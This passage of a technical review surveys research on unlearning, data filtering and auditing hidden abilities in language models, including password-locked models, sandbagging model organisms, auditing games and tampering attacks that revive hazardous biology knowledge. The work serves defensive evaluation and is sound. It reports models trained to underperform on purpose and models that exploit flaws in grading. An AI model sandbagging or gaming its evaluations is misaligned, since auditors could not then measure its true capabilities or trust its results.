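$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where *N* is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β scales the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 2 shrinks to 0.8 plus a little noise. Larger values of α made relearning slower and the repair longer. At the strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing power, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

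The results on a real model were less impressive. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The method made unlearned biology and cybersecurity knowledge harder to restore but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The repair used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. The researchers suspect that this was too little, which is plausible but needs testing, since a full repair would take far more compute.

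### Keeping the knowledge out

Filtering removes a subject from the training data before the model can learn it. O'Brien and colleagues first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of biological keywords. In one version, they removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another, they used a small language model to check each flagged document for the final stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and they saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

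The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered data, then fine-tuned them on about 24,000 scientific documents related to biological threats. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance to this fine-tuning after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not change their scores on hazardous biology, as one would expect if they had little knowledge of it to revive.

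Ten thousand steps is still a modest amount of training. Each run took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data is harder to get than computing power. The WMDP team reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to collect. The filtered models were also weaker than other open models of their size, and the researchers tested their knowledge only with multiple-choice questions.

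As in *TamperBench*, the result may depend on the fine-tuning settings. *DETER* (2026), a more recent study of suppression during pretraining, cites evidence that stronger settings can greatly reduce the durability that earlier work reported. *DETER* also compares its approach mainly with filtering, and explores whether developers could use the text that filtering excludes to make a model harder to fine-tune on that subject.

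Filtering individual tokens can be more precise than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed tokens about medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to preserve biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. On two medical exams, the filtered models did no better than guessing, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

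The factor of 7,000 measures how little the model knew before fine-tuning, and is a poor measure of how hard it would be to teach it medicine afterwards. In the fine-tuning tests, filtering was about ten times as robust as RMU, and this is the figure an auditor needs to judge what fine-tuning could revive. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of larger models, though the largest tested had 1.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

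### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

A filter needs accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that a classifier from O'Brien and colleagues caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A developer has to choose between losing useful text and letting some hazardous text through.

Shilov and colleagues instead let the model learn the unwanted subject in a reserved set of weights. Text labelled as unwanted updates only these weights. For text labelled as harmless, the model runs with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text with uncertain labels updates all the weights as usual. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. This is a form of pruning in which the developer decides before training where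 the knowledge will be.

The method, called SGTM (selective gradient masking), tolerates some missed labels. In a test with English and Spanish stories, unlabelled Spanish text still mostly updated the weights reserved for Spanish. When some Spanish text was unlabelled, SGTM removed the language more thoroughly than filtering did, although the model's English was slightly worse.

The researchers then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed biology. They measured how much biology text it took to bring each model's predictions back to the level of an ordinary model's.

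| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

SGTM was about as durable as the stricter filter and kept more knowledge of related subjects. Training with SGTM took 6% more computing power to reach a given level of general knowledge.

Token counts from different studies are comparable only if the target is the same. Shilov and colleagues reported thirteen million tokens for RMU, but they required the model to predict biology text as well as before, whereas Dang and colleagues, who revived biology in Zephyr-7B with five texts, measured answers to multiple-choice questions. Within Shilov and colleagues' study, the sevenfold difference between RMU and SGTM is good evidence that confinement does more than suppress knowledge.

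Newer designs divide the model further. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject, beside a large core that is always active. The label on each batch of training text determines which modules the batch updates, and the developer can later switch each subject's modules on or off. A company that keeps its weights private could let trusted biologists use modules that other customers can't. If a developer publishes the weights with those modules switched off, anyone can switch them on, so an auditor should check that the released files don't contain them.

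*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move hazardous knowledge in a finished mixture-of-experts model. Hazardous text trains only a group of target experts, while general text trains the other experts to work without them. The hazardous knowledge in the original experts is meant to decay, after which the developer can remove the target experts. This would take much less compute than pretraining again. But attention and several other shared parts, which also learned from the original data, stay frozen. A model treated this way therefore needs a relearning test before anyone assumes that it retains as little hazardous knowledge as a model pretrained on filtered data.

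### What an ignorant model can still do

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using knowledge supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and tested the models with and without the abstracts. The filtered models performed well when given the relevant abstract. Their residual capability on these questions was therefore high even with a modification budget of zero, if the tester could supply documents. Web search could also supply the documents, although a person with the same search tool could find them without the model.

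Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at using the abstracts and more resistant to prompts containing worked examples. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and the abstracts used together, so an auditor who tries each attack separately will miss the most effective one.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on propensities. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to provoke into harmful replies than unfiltered ones, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text did not consistently help against fine-tuning. They suggest that explaining a laboratory technique requires precise facts that few documents contain, while being abusive or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge. Filtering therefore probably can't keep a model from learning to be abusive, though it can keep one from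 learning how to culture a virus.

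## Telling revival from new learning

If a model can perform a task after fine-tuning, the training may have revived an ability that was already in the weights, or it may have taught the model something new. Only revival shows that pruning, unlearning or safety training failed to remove the ability. The final score isn't enough to distinguish the two, because enough training would bring a model that never had the ability to the same score as one that did. Researchers therefore compare how much training the model needs with how much a reference model needs, train on some facts and test on unrelated ones, or limit how much information the training can add.

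### The same training on a model that never knew

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) points out that the number of steps a model takes to recover a subject means little without a baseline. The image classifiers in *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) show why a baseline matters. Some were retrained without one class of picture and scored 0% on it. After one kind of relearning attack, these models recognised the missing class 66% of the time on average in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Models that had learned the class and then unlearned it with SCRUB reached only 24%. An auditor who saw only the 24% might have blamed SCRUB for leaving knowledge behind, even though models that had never seen the class learned more from the same attack. Those models had presumably already learned most of the shapes and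 textures they needed from the other nine classes.

The comparison can also go the other way. With a different attack on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the SCRUB models reached 41% and the retrained ones 23%. *UNO* (2025) found a similar split in image generators by subtracting the retrained model's recovery from the unlearned model's. Every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten material than the retrained one on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces. A method's success on one dataset is therefore a poor predictor of its success on another.

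The training settings have to be fair to both models. Lee and colleagues repeated their comparison of the bilingual and English-only models at several learning rates, and the bilingual model relearned Korean faster at every one. The gap therefore can't come from a learning rate that happened to suit one model.

The main obstacle is cost, since a proper reference model for a large language model needs a second pretraining run. For this reason, *UNO* gives no relearning results for its largest dataset. A developer can compare two small models instead, but must assume the result also holds for the large one.

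### Testing on facts the training never mentioned

Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids the second pretraining run. They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unconnected events in the 20th century, and make a model unlearn them all. They then fine-tune the model on four-fifths of the facts, *T*, and test it on the remaining fifth, *V*. Training on *T* provides almost no information about *V*, so if the model gets many more of the *V* facts right than it would by guessing, the knowledge must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

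Each fifth had 157 questions, which gave 628 for training. The main model was Llama 3 8B, and the unlearning methods were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the unwanted facts with ordinary training on other text. The researchers measured the result as

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

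For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods, at settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. In the test on years, even when RMU reduced accuracy on other subjects to 25%, retraining still brought back much of the forgotten material.

The recovery rate is not corrected for guessing. If the original model scored 60% on four-choice questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored about 53%. Guessing alone would give 25%, so the model would have recovered 28 of the 35 points above guessing, or about four-fifths, which is still most of the knowledge.

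The results differed for invented birthdays, which the models had learned in fine-tuning shortly before unlearning them. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. Guessing alone would give a rate of at least 25%, so these methods left little that the test could find. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to reverse. If so, experiments on recently installed knowledge, such as the invented authors in TOFU, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

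The researchers also used the birthdays to check the test itself. They took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on four-fifths of them. Its best score on the rest was 31.2%, which is slightly above guessing, but they had picked the best of several settings, and their margin of error was about 5 points. They had no such model for the facts from pretraining, so for those facts the test depends on how well they chose unrelated questions. A model pretrained on filtered data could provide this check for biology.

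Deeb and Roger also planted hidden knowledge to see whether the test would find it. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. The first half still held the information, but accuracy on the unlearned birthdays dropped from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on the others was 82%. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%.

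The test can miss knowledge if a model hides each fact in a different way, because exposing some facts would not expose the rest. It also doesn't work for skills. Nobody can divide programming into unrelated parts, so a model trained on four-fifths of it would learn something about the remaining fifth.

### Limiting what training can add

A broad skill takes a lot of information to describe, so if a very small change to a model produces one, most of the skill must have been there already. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by training only 13 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, and using fixed random matrices to spread their effect across the model. The whole change took 208 bits, the size of 26 characters of plain text. With reinforcement learning, it raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics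 word problems, from 76% to 91%. Choosing the best of seven learning rates could have added at most another 3 bits, and the total would still be too small to teach a model arithmetic.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway and colleagues, 2025) used an even simpler limit by training only randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and closing 95% of it took thousands to tens of thousands. Across task types, model sizes and model families, the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap closed followed a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off.

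The second half of the gap is harder to attribute to revival, because thousands of parameters can store a fair amount of new information. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that a language model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter if it meets each fact about 1,000 times in training. At that rate, 100 parameters would hold 200 bits and 10,000 parameters would hold 20,000 bits. A birth year within a given century takes less than 7 bits, so 20,000 bits could hold about 3,000 birth years. Limiting the number of trained parameters therefore gives good evidence of whether a broad skill was revived, but weaker evidence for a short list of facts, unless the auditor also tests facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

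Information can also enter through prompts and training examples. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put all of these on one scale, the length of the shortest program that brings a model to a given score:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here θ is the model's weights, δ is the target score on task *T*, and *P* is a program that can use the model. The program must contain any prompt, examples or added weights. It can use the model to compress text, so words the model would have predicted take up little space.

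A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) brought the pretrained Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. None of the three pretrained models tested had scored above 29.6% without help. The same methods brought the pretrained Olmo3-7B to 67.6%, but never got a version with random weights above 1.1%. The success of such a short program therefore depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

Safety training and other later stages can greatly change the length of the program needed to bring out an ability. Pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, but programs longer than 10,000 bits did little to improve the finished model's score. This may be partly because the later training included GSM8K's own practice problems. These figures are upper limits, since someone may find a shorter program. A low figure therefore shows that an ability is easy to bring out, but an ability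 with a high figure may also be easy to bring out, by a method nobody has found yet.

### Counting the bits a model absorbs

A limit shows how much training could have added, which may be far more than it did add. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of the actual amount that anyone can calculate from ordinary training records. Excess description length (EDL) uses the model's loss on each example just before it trains on that example. Measured in bits, the loss is 2 if the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.25, and about 0.2 if it gives it 0.87. EDL is the sum of these losses over the first pass through the *n* training examples, minus *n* times the finished model's average loss on new examples:

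$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};\, x_i, y_i) \;-\; n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

The weights after *i* − 1 examples are θ<sub>*i*−1</sub>, and θ\* are the final ones.

To see why this measures information, suppose two people have identical models and the same list of questions, but only one has the answers. She sends the answers one at a time, compressing each with her model's predictions, and both train their models on it before she sends the next. The sum in the formula is the total length of her message. The subtracted term is the message length needed to send the same number of new answers using the final trained model, so the difference is the information the model has absorbed.

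Suppose a model's losses on five examples are 2.0, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 bits, and its final test loss is 0.2. The losses add up to 3.1, and subtracting 5 × 0.2 leaves an EDL of 2.1 bits. Another model's loss falls steadily from 2.0 to 0.2 over 1,000 examples, and its final test loss is also 0.2. Its average loss is about 1.1, so the sum is about 1,100, and subtracting 1,000 × 0.2 leaves an EDL of about 900 bits. Both models start and finish at the same loss, but the second absorbed more than 400 times as much information, which suggests that training taught it something new and only revived what the first model had already learned.

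Memorising the training data doesn't count towards EDL, because the final loss is measured on new examples. If the answers are random choices among four options, a sensible model's loss is 2 bits per example throughout, and after 1,000 examples EDL is 2,000 − 2,000 = 0 bits. But EDL is also near zero when bad training stops a model from learning something it could have learned. A low EDL therefore suggests revival only if performance has improved substantially.

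It helps to repeat the training with different amounts of data. Donoway and colleagues describe teaching with a simple model in which a task consists of *K* separate concepts, and the learner has to see an example of each. If knowing a concept lowers the loss on questions about it by Δ bits, and the training data has on average *r* = *n*/*K* examples of each concept, the average EDL per example is about

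$$\frac{\mathrm{EDL}}{n} \approx \frac{\Delta}{r}\left(1 - e^{-r} - r\,e^{-r}\right)$$

The table compares the revived ability above to a task that has 100 concepts of 1 bit each. The revived ability absorbs 2.1 bits in total, no matter how many examples follow.

| Training examples | Revived ability, bits per example | Taught ability, bits per example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
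| 200 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.10 |

With only five examples, the figure is higher for the revived ability, because the model that needs teaching has barely begun to learn. With more examples, the figure for revival falls steadily, while the figure for teaching rises and then falls. An auditor who tested with only five examples could easily mistake revival for new learning, or the reverse.

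Donoway and colleagues report that real models show both patterns. The experiments used Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. When the researchers randomly shuffled the answers, EDL fell to nearly zero. *Bits That Count* (2026), the follow-up, also covers reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. It found that bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out an existing ability.

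### Learning only the form of an answer

Fine-tuning often teaches a model how to format its answers before it teaches anything about the subject. Suppose a program marks a multiple-choice test with four options per question, and accepts only replies such as "The answer is C". A model that has learned the subject but writes long paragraphs scores 0%, and a few examples might raise that to 80%. A model that never learned the subject also starts at 0%. Once it learns the format, its score rises to 25% through random guessing, which could look like partial revival.

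Format also distorts EDL. Suppose a model already knows the subject, and the words "The answer is" take 10 bits to encode on the first example, 2 on the second and none afterwards. Its EDL is 12 bits even if it learns nothing about the subject. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer. An auditor can also teach the format beforehand with harmless questions, or show it in the prompt.

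Answer format may explain part of the gain from training 13 parameters. The untrained model could already solve most of the problems, scoring 76% in the main comparison and 88.2% in earlier work that Morris and colleagues also quote. In the comparison that starts from 88.2%, training 13 parameters raised the score only to 91.8%. If the starting scores differ because of how the model had to present its answers, much of the 15-point gain in the main comparison came from better presentation rather than better mathematics.

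### New skills from familiar parts

A model may never have had a skill and still learn it from very little information, if it already has the parts. In one experiment that Donoway and colleagues describe, first teaching a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, cut the information it needed for the target task by a factor of 10 to 100. Training on the target task then showed the pattern of revival instead of teaching. This is the best evidence that EDL responds to what a model already knows, because the researchers changed the model's knowledge themselves. It also means that a low EDL doesn't prove the model once had the whole skill.

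The reference model therefore has to have the same background knowledge as the unlearned model. Suppose a developer unlearns virology and keeps general biology. A reference model trained without any biology would learn virology very slowly. The unlearned model would learn it faster and seem to have kept a lot of virology, though its general biology might explain the difference. A better reference model would be trained on general biology but not on virology.

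A model can sometimes get each step of a task right and yet be able to complete the whole task only in theory. Suppose a task has five steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time. It completes the task about once in 100,000 attempts, so an ordinary test would show no successes. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the task 59% of the time.

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) deal with such cases by asking what a model could produce within a finite budget before training. Training brings out an existing capability if it makes those behaviours more frequent, and creates one if it puts new behaviours within reach. By this definition, the five-step skill is new to somebody who can make 100 attempts, but not to somebody who can make a million and has a program to pick out the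 successes. Li and Liu offer no single way to calculate what is within reach, so the definition is more useful for making auditors state their budget than for settling disputed cases.

### Results that depend on the training method

A sudden improvement can look like new learning when training has only made a rare behaviour common. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for drifting from the original model. If one answer earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by *e*<sup>1/β</sup>. If β is 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. An answer that the model originally gave once in 1,000 attempts would then appear about 96% of the time, but one with an original probability of one in a billion would still appear only about once in 45,000 attempts.

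Reinforcement learning also needs some successes to start from. In the version Morris and colleagues describe, each attempt changes the weights in proportion to its reward, so if every attempt fails and earns zero, the model learns nothing. If a model improves rapidly when rewarded only for right answers, that is good evidence that it could already succeed occasionally.

Supervised training, in which the model copies written solutions, can make the same ability look much harder to bring out. Morris and colleagues compared the two training methods on GSM8K, starting from 76% accuracy.

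| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Their explanation is that a written solution contains a lot of irrelevant detail, such as its wording, which the model has to learn along with the useful part. A reward carries much less information, but all of it is about whether the answer was right. The model made four attempts at each problem, so the rewards gave it at most 4 bits per problem on each pass through the data. An auditor who used only supervised training on 13 parameters would have seen less than half of the available gain.

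EDL also depends on the training method. Donoway and colleagues show that a learning rate ten times lower can raise it, because the losses fall more slowly during the first pass. The 900 bits in the earlier example could therefore come from a suppressed ability trained with a badly chosen learning rate. To check for this, an auditor can train the reference model in the same way and try several settings on both models. Donoway and colleagues define EDL only for supervised training, so for reinforcement learning an auditor has to rely on the other controls.

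## Fine-tuning as a test for hidden abilities and tendencies

When a model still fails at a dangerous task after fine-tuning, an auditor can't tell from the result whether the model lacks the ability or the fine-tuning was too weak. Researchers therefore test their elicitation methods (the prompts, tools or training used to get the best performance a model is already capable of) on model organisms, which are models in which they have deliberately hidden an ability. Because they know how well these models can perform, they can check which methods reveal the hidden ability. Success on model organisms is a reason to trust a method on other models only if those models hide their abilities in a similar way.

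### Models locked with a password

The standard organism is a password-locked model, which performs well only when the prompt contains a password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models by fine-tuning a capable model on two sets of examples at once:

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x, y) : y \sim \pi_{\text{weak}}(x)\} \;\cup\; \{(\text{pwd} + x + \text{pwd},\, y) : y \sim \pi_{\text{strong}}(x)\}$$

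Here *x* is a problem and *y* is an answer. The answers come from a weak model, π<sub>weak</sub>, when the problem lacks the password and from a strong one, π<sub>strong</sub>, when it includes the password. For example, a DeepSeek coding model with 7 billion parameters learned to program as badly as Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, unless it saw the password. The researchers then tried to unlock the models without the password. They used the score with the password to measure how much ability there was to recover.

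Fine-tuning needed very few good examples. On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving competition mathematics problems, training repeatedly on a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, took a few hundred examples. A choice among four letters carries at most 2 bits of information, while every line of a complete program is an example of good work. Prompting did much worse. Worked examples in the prompt didn't help, and guessed passwords helped only if they were very close to the real one.

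Fine-tuning also unlocked abilities on problems unlike the examples. Greenblatt and colleagues locked one model on both programming and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on 512 examples from only one. They also fine-tuned other locked models on a single branch of mathematics or a single group of MMLU subjects. This usually worked about as well as training on every locked subject, although the results varied within MMLU. It even worked when each subject had its own password, but those locks were weaker to begin with. Examples from subjects outside the locked set were not very effective.

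Good examples may be hard to get for the abilities that worry auditors most. When the researchers fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, which were often wrong, the models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their scores with the password, no matter how many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude, so that test may have underestimated the model. Fine-tuning on correct answers can also fail to restore the full ability if the model can't imitate them well, which probably explains why models trained to explain bugs in code never regained their full score.

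Reinforcement learning is an alternative when people can recognise good answers but can't write them. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems in each of 50 rounds and then trained on 64 of its best answers. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining bugs, if the weak model it imitated was good enough. Pythia-1B is very bad at competition mathematics, so a model imitating it rarely produced a correct answer to reward, and the results were worse. When the lock made a model output random tokens, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

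Fine-tuning on poor examples and reinforcement learning can recover hidden ability better together than separately. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) studied models trained to underperform in mathematics, science and competitive programming. Fine-tuning on a much weaker model's answers stopped the deliberate underperformance but did not bring out the full ability, and reinforcement learning then recovered the rest. Reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the models to exploit flaws in the grading. The combination failed if a model could distinguish training from normal use, because it could then perform well in training and underperform again afterwards.

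Locks added by fine-tuning might be unusually easy to undo, since fine-tuning often leaves the original ability intact. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained toy models with 18 million parameters to apply short chains of functions to numbers. Some models had the lock from the start of training, while others learned the full task first and the lock later. Models locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but the number was still small.

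Experiments on toy models can't settle what would happen in a large one. A password lock is also a simple rule, and the researchers had trained each model to perform well with the password, so good performance may have been easier to bring out than a naturally hidden ability would be. They also didn't try to make the locks resist fine-tuning, as a developer trying to deceive an auditor might.

### Locks that resist steering

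In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) combined password locking with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations, to build model organisms whose hidden abilities are harder to bring out. They compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering, which changes the activations while the model runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting could bring out the hidden ability in both ordinary password-locked models and the new organisms, but steering could not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the new organisms. Combining methods seemed to help, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever an auditor has the access to do it.

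Prompting worked on one task but failed on another. This matters for auditors, who often use multiple-choice tests because they are easy to mark. A method that works on these tests may still miss an ability to write working code.

A later study suggests why steering has trouble with these locks. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, built their own circuit-broken organisms from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They started with a password lock and then trained the model further to minimise

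$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{no password}}\big[\max(0, \cos(h_\ell, h_\ell^0))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{password}}\big[\|h_\ell - h_\ell^0\|^2\big]$$

where *h<sub>ℓ</sub>* is the activations at layer ℓ, *h<sub>ℓ</sub>*<sup>0</sup> is what they were before this second stage, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pushes activations away from their old direction when the password is missing. The second keeps them the same when it is present. Both apply across a band of middle layers.

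Tan and colleagues then tried to undo the lock by editing one direction in one layer. Suppose the activations average (5, 1) with the password and (1, 1) without it. The edit sets the first number to 5 and leaves the second alone, so (0.8, 3) becomes (5, 3). This undoes the lock if the lock depends only on the first number. The edit unlocked 28 of the 33 organisms without circuit breaking, and the median recovery was 96% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy. It unlocked none of the 15 circuit-broken organisms, and their median recovery was 2%. Circuit breaking had changed the activations in many directions and layers, so correcting one direction in one layer had almost no effect.

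The edit also requires knowing the password, because the researchers calculated the target value from prompts containing it. Fine-tuning needs only correct answers and can adjust every layer at once, which may be why it still works on locks of this kind. Tan and colleagues did not fine-tune their organisms, so they did not test this explanation directly.

The circuit-broken models did not require the exact password, however. Inserting the stored attention data from a password into the model's calculation, which is mathematically equivalent to putting the password in the prompt, fully restored the ability. Data from a wrong password in the same format worked equally well. So even when steering cannot restore a locked ability, a prompt that resembles the right one can, at least on multiple-choice science questions.

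### When the auditor doesn't know which model is locked

In these studies the researchers knew that every organism had something to find, but auditors don't know this about the models they examine, and they also have to avoid accusing harmless ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested auditing under these conditions with two teams at the UK AI Security Institute and partner organisations. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. The other team had to identify the underperforming models without knowing how many there were.

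The auditing team classified one model correctly using only prompts and measurements of activations, and two once it could fine-tune the models. For each task, the team fine-tuned for many passes on one correct solution from a stronger model and kept the pass that gave the highest score. This exposed Cedar, a model that underperformed on many tasks. But Baobab, a harmless model, also improved by 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, so the team wrongly continued to suspect it. A smaller model that the team knew to be harmless also gained 10 points on a reasoning test.

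The team missed the other underperforming model, Oak, which held back only on a set of hacking challenges. These challenges involved using tools, and the team ran out of time to set up training for them, so it fine-tuned Oak on other tasks. Oak's score on the hacking challenges did not improve. Unlocking did spread to other tasks in Greenblatt and colleagues' models, but those models were locked on the tasks that the training examples came from. Oak was already performing as well as it could on the tasks used for fine-tuning, so training on them was unlikely to change whatever held it back on hacking.

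After the game, the researchers found that fine-tuning on a single example of the right task would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by 13. An auditor who attributed the whole fine-tuning gain to deliberate underperformance would therefore have overestimated that underperformance nearly threefold. The distortion was even greater in noughts and crosses, where the computer opponent always played the same way. After training on one winning game, most models could win nearly every time by repeating its moves.

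Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing deliberate underperformance may be easier than detecting it. Removal may be enough for a risk assessment, because a model that reaches a dangerous score after training on one example is a concern whether or not it was underperforming deliberately before. The reason for the earlier low score matters more to an auditor who must decide whether the developer or the model is hiding something. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that works out for itself when to underperform.

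### Testing unlearned models with prompts and tampering

Fine-tuning also reveals abilities that nobody locked on purpose. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight unlearning methods. They saved eight versions of the model during each training run, added one public model, and attacked all 65 in 11 ways.

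Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. Three were automated searches for strings of text that raise the score, one had another model write and improve the text, and one used a prompt written by the researchers. The other six tampered with the model itself. Two altered its activations, one pruned 15% of its weights, and three fine-tuned it, either on Wikipedia text or on biology papers. The table shows how the best version from each method scored on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing gets 25%. The last column is a score out of 10 for the quality of the model's written answers before any attack.

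| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
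| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

An auditor who used only prompts would have rated circuit breaking a near-complete success, because it had barely affected the model's writing and no prompt raised the biology score above 28%. Yet tampering restored most of what the model had lost. TAR was the only method that withstood tampering, but its model could barely write a coherent answer. As in *TamperBench*, part of TAR's apparent resistance may just be damage to the model.

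Even the prompt results may slightly overstate what remained in the weights, because a prompt can itself add information. A string of 100 freely chosen tokens can carry about 1,500 bits. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that an optimised string raised one model's WMDP biology score from 39.9% to 53.8%, and interpreted the gain as knowledge added by the prompt. In Che and colleagues' tests, the best prompt also raised the original model's score, from 70% to 75%.

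Undoing the unlearning took very little training. Che and colleagues report that their fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps and 128 examples, although their list of settings includes some runs with up to 50 steps and 400 examples. The most informative attack is the shortest, in which one step on 64 harmless biology texts raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. That step can't have taught the model much about dangerous biology, so the model must already have had the knowledge, or at least the ability to handle the questions. Recovered exam technique could explain most of a rise to about 50%, since always picking the longest option gets 46%, but it is less likely to explain the scores of 64% to 71% after the best attacks.

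Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could help predict the effects of prompt attacks that nobody has thought of yet. This matters for models with private weights, whose users can change only the prompt. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers raised the score at least as much as the best of five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a prompt attack that was kept secret from most of the researchers, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Developers can fine-tune a model before release to get a cautious estimate of what a clever prompt might achieve, but the estimate isn't guaranteed, since the secret attack beat fine-tuning on five models.

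The milder kinds of tampering (altering activations, pruning, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text) usually brought back less knowledge, but their success tended to correlate with that of the prompt attacks. Adding tampering results to a statistical model that predicted how well the worst prompt attack would work raised the correlation between predictions and results from 0.77 to 0.83. Only pruning and Wikipedia fine-tuning still correlated clearly with the success of the secret attack.

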